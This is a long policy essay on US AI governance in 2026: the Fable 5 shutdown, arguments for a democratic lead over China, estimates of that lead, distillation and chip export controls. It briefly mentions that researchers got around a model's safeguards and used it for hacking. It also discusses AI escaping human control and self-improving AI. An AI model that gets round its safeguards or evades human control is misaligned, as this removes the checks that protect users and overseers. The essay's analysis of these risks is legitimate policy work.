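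The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes a clause that rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

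The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the shutdown to reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it for hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. The government let Fable return on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models.

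The administration also restricted OpenAI, though less severely. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a wider launch about two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Trump had made the same argument in May, but his administration still restricted both companies.

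Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government now decides which models are dangerous, who may use them early and when the public gets them. Other companies can see from the action against Anthropic what might happen if they refuse. The administration completed its testing framework in August but has kept it secret. Conner warns that a president could use this power to favour friendly companies, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

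Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but critics on the right have used similar language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary licensing regime. Just Security notes, however, that the order cites no law that would allow mandatory licensing, and expects that courts would quickly block it. But a company would have to sue first, and De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that the labs think resisting would hurt them more than complying.

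"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It is less certain that every frontier model now needs permission, because only two cases are well documented and the framework is secret. The motive is also disputed. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the shutdown was probably mostly a way to punish the company. Conner concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too.

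### Which rules a race favours

The federal government's actions in 2026 fit Johansen and Kruck's theory, that geopolitical rivalry makes states want more control over private developers, better than Abiri's expectation that competition will produce ever less regulation. The administration fought state laws that require companies to publish safety plans, then took control of model releases itself.

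The choice is odd if the goal is speed. SB 53 requires companies to write documents and report accidents, while the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks. Federal officials seem to have applied the race argument mainly to rules that others would enforce. They found it much less persuasive when they could present a restriction as national defence and decide themselves when to lift it.

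State politicians have different incentives because they don't run foreign policy and their voters want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Competition has therefore mostly kept public, civilian rules out of federal law, where a president who cares about the lead over China can block them, but it hasn't eliminated them.

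Security review can follow clear, public rules. De Mooy points to older export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review and a deadline for finishing it. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to put a public process into law, because a later president could easily undo one created by executive action.

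Unpredictable control could also weaken the lead it is supposed to protect. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A foreign business that fears this can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off.

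## The argument that democracies must win, and its critics

Appeals to a race would have little force in Washington if nobody minded who won. Many people in American AI mind very much, including some of those most worried about the technology. They fear what an autocracy, above all the Chinese Communist Party, would do with the most powerful systems. Their case for staying ahead goes roughly like this:

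1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive military and economic power.
2. Someone will build it soon, whatever any one company or country decides.
3. An autocracy in the lead would use it to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
4. Democracies cannot trust autocratic rivals to stop.
5. Democracies must therefore stay ahead, and they can use their lead to make AI safe.

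### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a blunt version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that does its own research to squeeze years of progress into months, so a country a few months behind might never catch up. The same speed would make treaties fragile, because when two countries are nearly level, either could win by cheating briefly. His solution was a large lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

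Sam Altman made a gentler case the following month in a Washington Post op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He described a choice between an AI that America and its allies develop and share, and one that hostile states or movements use "to cement and expand their power" (Losey, 2024, *The Future of AI*). In the op-ed, he asked for tighter security at American labs, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a coherent policy of "commercial diplomacy". He also told Axios (2024) that he wanted a global coalition under American leadership.

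Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the argument in the most detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he saw no strong reason to think AI would naturally favour democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. The best result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

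Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much darker. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei warns that drone armies would not refuse, and that AI could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He ranks the possible abusers by how much they worry him: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

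Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagined a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. He thought a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The coalition in this essay has entry conditions, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and Amodei hopes every country will eventually join.

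### Whether a lead would be decisive

The comparison with swordsmen depends on a three-year gap. Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The gap would have to grow a great deal before either country could overpower the other. Amodei thinks it could, because each generation of AI helps design the next, which may let the leader pull further ahead. Much of the case for decisive power therefore rests on a forecast about recursive self-improvement.

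In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his case more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when the country with the best AI would still need factories to build its drones, as well as energy, minerals and logistics.

A rival with nuclear weapons would also be very hard to coerce. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He admits these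 methods may not be feasible but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. This is a good reason to protect the deterrent, but it gives weaker support to the claim that whoever is ahead in AI will rule the world.

If a lead would be decisive, the country about to lose the race has a reason to act first. Rendall and colleagues, whose title lists war as one of three risks, doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over AI today, partly because superintelligence still seems like science fiction to most policymakers and partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

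These critics argue that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking such an attack, and then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. Supporters of racing can answer that falling behind would also be dangerous. But if they justify racing by how much the winner would gain, they also need to account for how China would react to losing.

Another of the three risks is that the other side pulls ahead. At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States.

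### What an autocracy would do with it

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about repression. Amodei points out that China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI to repress the Uyghurs. Coercion of other countries is harder to predict. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs article, objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic and that the relevant question is whether a country is aggressive. By that test, the article argues, the United States has a poor record, including an invasion under the current president.

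The distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's worry. A government that has not attacked its neighbours might attack them once it could do so safely, and its citizens' freedom matters even if it never attacks anyone.

Staying ahead would do little for those citizens, however. A model six months behind the frontier may well be good enough for a police force to search people's messages. Amodei concedes that even if several powers had equally strong AI, each could repress its own population. He thinks a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit such abuses, but one only slightly ahead would have little leverage over what happens inside China.

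Some critics think the fear of China has older roots. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney (2024) connects American talk of an AI arms race to a long history of racial fears about East Asia and to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of a clash of civilisations. On this view, people who grew up with stories about a menacing, technologically advanced East find the threat plausible before they look at the evidence.

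Amodei says that he feels no animus towards China and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from the repression he fears. His ranking is also fairly consistent with his stated principle. He worries less about other autocracies because they don't build frontier models. The history of an idea can't show that it is false. McInerney's argument is a better reason to check particular claims about Chinese intentions than to dismiss concern about the Chinese government.

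### Whether a rival would stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to prevent them.

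The claim that companies are racing is more convincing than the claim that countries are. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public words or actions that it is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. If that is right, the people who argue that "someone will build it soon" are largely describing their own plans. They could change those plans, at least for a while, although China might then speed up.

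Amodei makes one exception to his scepticism about international agreements. He thinks countries might jointly restrict the use of AI for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". That reasoning seems to apply beyond biology, since a ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power has a strong interest in keeping control of its own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On The Adolescence of Technology* asked what evidence of danger would cause China to stop, which is a better question than whether dictators are trustworthy.

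Aschenbrenner's point about cheating still applies. Even if China believed that uncontrolled AI would be terrible, it might break an agreement because it suspected America of cheating. But this argument is about verification, and it applies to democracies too.

Chinese officials describe the problem differently. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposed technological monopolies, blocs that divide countries by ideology, and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, and it called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has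 a new front* (2026) that China's account of the November 2026 talks between Trump and Xi included the phrase "always under human control".

These positions suit a country that is behind and short of chips. The principle of non-interference would also protect the domestic surveillance that Amodei wants to stop. Even so, both governments want humans to keep control of AI.

Amodei's language could make it harder to build on that. He raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, and he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Chinese leadership is unlikely to believe that people who say this want only a safety agreement. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic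 hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto).

The effect may not be large. American and Soviet leaders signed arms treaties while condemning each other's systems, and a shared fear can be enough for a narrow agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. His coalition would leave members in charge of their own affairs, except that they would have to give up AI-powered repression. China could therefore join only by changing how it governs, which the hotline does not require.

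### Whether a lead buys safety

The third risk in Rendall and colleagues' paper is that humans lose control of superintelligent AI altogether, in which case it makes no difference which country built it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a similar objection to the entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that the United States would control whatever it won.

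Amodei answers that care reduces the danger and that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, but in the model a given lead provides less safety when there is more enmity between the two sides. Persuading people that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny raises enmity, so arguing for a lead in this way can offset the safety gained from it.

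Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

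By September 2026, Amodei had decided that the industry needed to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But he insisted that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also acknowledged that the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

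Suppose America is seven months ahead and China keeps going at full speed. If American labs work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month. After 14 months the two are level, and the Americans have gained seven months for safety work. That is well short of the year or two Amodei wanted, and it leaves no margin. (ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that China would keep going at full speed, since Chinese labs learn so much from American ones.)

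On these figures, staying ahead cannot by itself provide the time Amodei thinks safety requires. Democracies would have to lengthen their lead or get China to slow down too, and he proposes trying both. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that the main task was to avoid squandering an advantage democracies already had. Export controls may well lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that America wants a joint slowdown for the sake of safety.

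Letting China win could still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and that developer could be Chinese. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to enter.

### Who gains from the argument

AI company leaders have an obvious interest in a theory that makes their products vital to freedom. In his op-ed, Altman asked the government to help build infrastructure that his company needed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

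Suspicion of Anthropic comes from both the left and the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's speed could help keep Anthropic ahead. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) accuses the company of wanting strict chip controls because they leave more and cheaper chips for big American labs. It argues that selling chips abroad strengthens American influence, while cutting off China's supply pushes China to make its own.

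Anthropic has accepted some commercial costs. It told the Senate that it had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. These choices make pure self-interest a less likely motive, though they don't rule it out, since a leading company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small one. The critics' case is strongest on who should set the rules. If the technology is as important as Amodei believes, neither he nor Altman should decide how fast it develops.

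### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats this as Amodei's central thesis. He entirely rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses, such as defending Ukraine, but worries that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

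The US government soon tested that condition. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In late February 2026, Newsmax reported that the Pentagon was close to cutting ties with the company after months of argument. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

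Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

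Anthropic was willing to work for the state. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations.

The Pentagon had a reasonable democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army has a serious problem if its suppliers can decide which orders it carries out. The Pentagon's refusal to accept limits also doesn't prove that it planned to spy on Americans. But if companies can't set the limits, the law must, and Amodei thinks American law has large gaps. The government can buy personal data from private brokers and analyse it in bulk. It could probably also record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI would make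 it practical to search the recordings.

An American victory would therefore not guarantee that the government used AI democratically. Rendall and colleagues even warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. But the dispute also shows a difference between the two systems. Anthropic could publicly refuse its own government, sue it and win in one court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army.

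That difference depends on institutions that AI could weaken, so Amodei wants Congress to strengthen them. He proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, an end to bulk purchases of personal data for domestic surveillance, and possibly an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, controlled by judges or a legal review panel. Congress could pass all of these without slowing AI development.

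## How far ahead the United States is and what slowing down would cost

Amodei argues that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If so, the case against restraint depends on how large that lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up. Calculations that assume China would continue at full speed probably underestimate how long the lead would last, because Chinese labs get much of their progress from American ones.

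### Measuring the lead

The estimate that ChinaTalk considers most thorough comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day, Epoch calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 this gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In mid-December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3 from April.

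The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Strictly speaking, the lead is how long China would need to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast. If Chinese labs advanced at three quarters of the American speed, a seven-month gap measured by looking back would mean a lead of more than nine months.

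Release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

Other measures give very different results. Stanford HAI concluded in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead (reported in MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers*, 2026). That percentage compares the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives as 1,503 and 1,464. On Arena's scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. But people asking everyday questions may hardly notice the difference between two strong models, even if one is much better at a long programming task.

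In July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put the American lead over China at a few weeks. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of six to seven months for one leading Chinese model and warned that it could reach nine. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models anyone can download were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Some of this variation is due to timing, because labs release models every few months and each release changes the gap suddenly. A reasonable estimate is six or seven months for public models, and eight or nine if unreleased American models are included.

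### What China gets from American labs

In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another rider to meet less wind. ChinaTalk uses the word for all the ways a follower in AI advances with less effort by staying close behind the leader. The best documented is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

To distill a stronger model, a lab sends it millions of questions, records its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. American labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of computing power, and a lab that distills the resulting model gets much of the benefit without running the failed attempts. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent with 800,000 examples from its own most powerful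 model, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Followers save money and effort in other ways too. By waiting a few months, they can buy training data for much less than American labs paid. They also know which ideas work. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed rivals that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

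The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the fact that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

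A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation recovers the equivalent of two doublings, so it helps Chinese labs about as much as having four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this comparison.

These numbers fit together a little too neatly, because subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves roughly the observed gap and nothing for other kinds of drafting to explain. If unreleased models add two months to the American lead, all kinds of drafting together recover only about 4.5 months, unless the 13-month figure is too low. That figure may well be too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, while IFP's figures imply about 11 months for the same advantage.

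Some people who work with these models think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come from later reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic documented as "very mixed". But Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil rivals' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He was describing only one company, but he had little reason to exaggerate how much Chinese AI depends on American labs.

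### What two kinds of slowdown would cost

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown.

A calculation with IFP's figures shows why. Without distillation, China would be 13 months behind. If American labs give up S months of progress and distillation always halves the remaining gap, the American lead is (13 − S) ÷ 2 months. If China's progress instead continues as before, whatever American labs do, the lead is 6.5 − S months.

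| Cut in American computing power | Months of progress given up | Lead if China's progress is unaffected | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| One half | 3.25 | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 months |
| Fifteen sixteenths | 13 | China leads by 6.5 months | 0 |

In the last column, each month that American labs give up shortens their lead by only half a month, because Chinese labs have less to copy. American labs could work at half speed for 26 months before China caught up, and would gain 13 months for safety work. That is at the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, but it would use up the entire lead.

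ChinaTalk examined two kinds of policy in December 2026. One restricts what labs can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects America to lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. The table is consistent with that, since even a cut of three quarters leaves a lead of about three months. But a single cut delays progress only once, so to keep slowing the labs, the government would have to tighten the limit as they added chips.

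A limit on automated research, by contrast, shrinks the American lead more the longer it lasts. Suppose American labs stop using AI to automate their research for a year, while Chinese labs continue and therefore advance a quarter faster. The gap without distillation falls from 13 months to 10, and the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 5.

The other policy lets labs keep building but makes them wait longer before release to test for dangers. Suppose labs now release every model as soon as it is ready, and the government imposes a six-month delay. The newest model that China can copy is then six months old and only seven months ahead of what China could build alone. Distillation closes half of that seven-month gap, so China is 3.5 months behind the best public model but 9.5 months behind the best model inside an American lab. The delay therefore adds three months to the real lead, although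 China appears to be catching up if only public models are compared.

ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese AI, and perhaps widen it. The delays would cost American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. Because delays wouldn't slow the growth of capability, they would do little about a dangerous model that escaped before release.

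### What could reverse the result

These estimates assume that outsiders can see how good Chinese AI is. A government determined to win could tell a lab to keep its best model secret, and the measured gap would then be larger than the real one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough computing power for a leading training run, not as much as the United States has. If China put most of its chips into one project while American companies divided theirs among competing models and millions of customers, the American advantage in computing power for that run might be four to one. The gap without distillation would then be 6.5 months, and a slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead. CSIS expects this kind of concentration to become harder, since a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

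Theft would be worse, because a stolen model would close the whole gap at once. If American labs were moving slowly, Chinese labs could then pass them. Arbel and Tokson think American companies' security is often inadequate against skilled intruders working for a state. Long release delays would make security more important, because the unreleased models would be further ahead of anything China had.

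Recursive self-improvement could make an American slowdown more or less risky. If American labs stopped automating research, a Chinese lab that continued might speed up enough to overtake them without copying anyone. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk believes that Chinese labs are closest to the Americans in autonomous coding, where they have also borrowed most. But some researchers at Chinese labs suspect that self-improvement will require sophisticated infrastructure that distillers lack. The experiments would also require chips, which China is short of. An American slowdown is therefore least risky before Chinese models can do most AI research themselves.

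### Chip controls and action against distillation

Supporters of export controls want to widen the United States' 13-month lead over China, while supporters of action against distillation want to stop China from closing half of it. Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that doing both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

IFP's figures make that range plausible. Ending distillation would restore the full 13 months. A longer lead would require cutting off China's access to American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent the largest share in data centres abroad. In a Hudson Institute publication, David Feith cites an IFP estimate that China's own chipmaker Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States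 in 2026. If China's total computing power fell to that share of America's, the lead would be 18 to 22 months. Reaching that point would take years, because Chinese companies would keep the American chips they already own.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, so one impressive Chinese model does not prove that the controls have failed. Enforcement affects how well they work. Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after the United States threatened to restrict its supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, a Chinese lab, had allegedly postponed releases because it could no longer get as much computing power.

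Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers. According to Anthropic's early evidence, these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but the company expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that a coding model's actions remain visible on the customer's own computer, so a rival can still learn from them.

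Critics of both policies argue that they make the rivalry worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that chip controls prevent the United States and China from agreeing on safety rules. It also warns that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to building artificial general intelligence with chips made in Taiwan. It quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft. In July 2026, Beijing denounced American "hegemony" over AI and threatened trade retaliation.

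The two governments set up their hotline for AI incidents while the United States was tightening its controls, so the controls haven't prevented all cooperation, but they may have made a larger agreement less likely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead expect a longer lead to give America more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks. Greater leverage seems more likely if American officials say what they would accept in return for relaxing the controls.

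A related worry is that restrictions push China to become self-sufficient. In the calculation above, ending distillation never helps China overtake, because American labs still keep their lead until they have given up 13 months. But if ending it leads Chinese labs to build up their own capability, that 13-month margin shrinks. Zhang gave up distillation on the grounds that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. China wants independence anyway, though. When the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's best chips in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers.

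### Whether China wants the same thing

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story, and much of what Chinese companies do supports this view. JPMorganChase describes America as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on widespread use of AI, especially in physical systems. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would worry more about a lag of one or two years if it believed in superintelligence. On this view, China is content to follow quickly and hopes to win with robots, drones and factories.

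The evidence against him comes mainly from individual companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source in China who said DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Instead, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, decided that artificial general intelligence was a good bet. Liang and Zhang have both said that imitation would leave China behind, which suggests they would like to lead. This falls short of a national effort to build superintelligence, but DeepSeek's change of direction shows that an American breakthrough can give Chinese developers a new goal.

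China's intentions affect the risk of slowing down. If China mainly wants useful products, it has less reason to rush to overtake an American industry that has slowed down for safety. But even if China has no plan to build superintelligence, it might still build it a few months after the Americans do by continuing to follow them.

Arbel and Tokson think that "race" is the wrong word even if both countries want the most powerful AI, because there is no finish line like the first Moon landing in the space race. Like Abiri, they expect any lead in AI to be temporary because knowledge spreads, so an American company that speeds up also helps its rivals. They acknowledge that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have given countries decades-long leads, but attribute those leads to manufacturing skill and industrial capacity. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to disable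 or subjugate the other side, and that supporters of the race should admit it if that is what they mean.

This is a good argument against treating a few months' lead as a permanent victory, but it doesn't show that a temporary lead is useless. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that a government can use the short period before a discovery spreads to build defences.

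### How large a lead is enough

On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, kept hearing that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded in December 2026 that, in practice, the answer was always "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks the anxiety persists because people treat any Chinese strength as a sign that China is about to win. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to the prominent researchers who have returned to China. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become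 a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

The best answer to Qian is that wanting a larger lead can be reasonable when nobody knows how much time safety work will need or how quickly self-improving AI could change the balance. But this only justifies a generous target, which can still be a specific number of months. Suppose the government wants to give up a year of progress and still be three months ahead at the end. If distillation keeps halving the lead, the United States would need to start 18 months ahead before counting distillation. IFP estimates that lead at 13 months, which would let the government give up seven months, or ten if it first stopped distillation.

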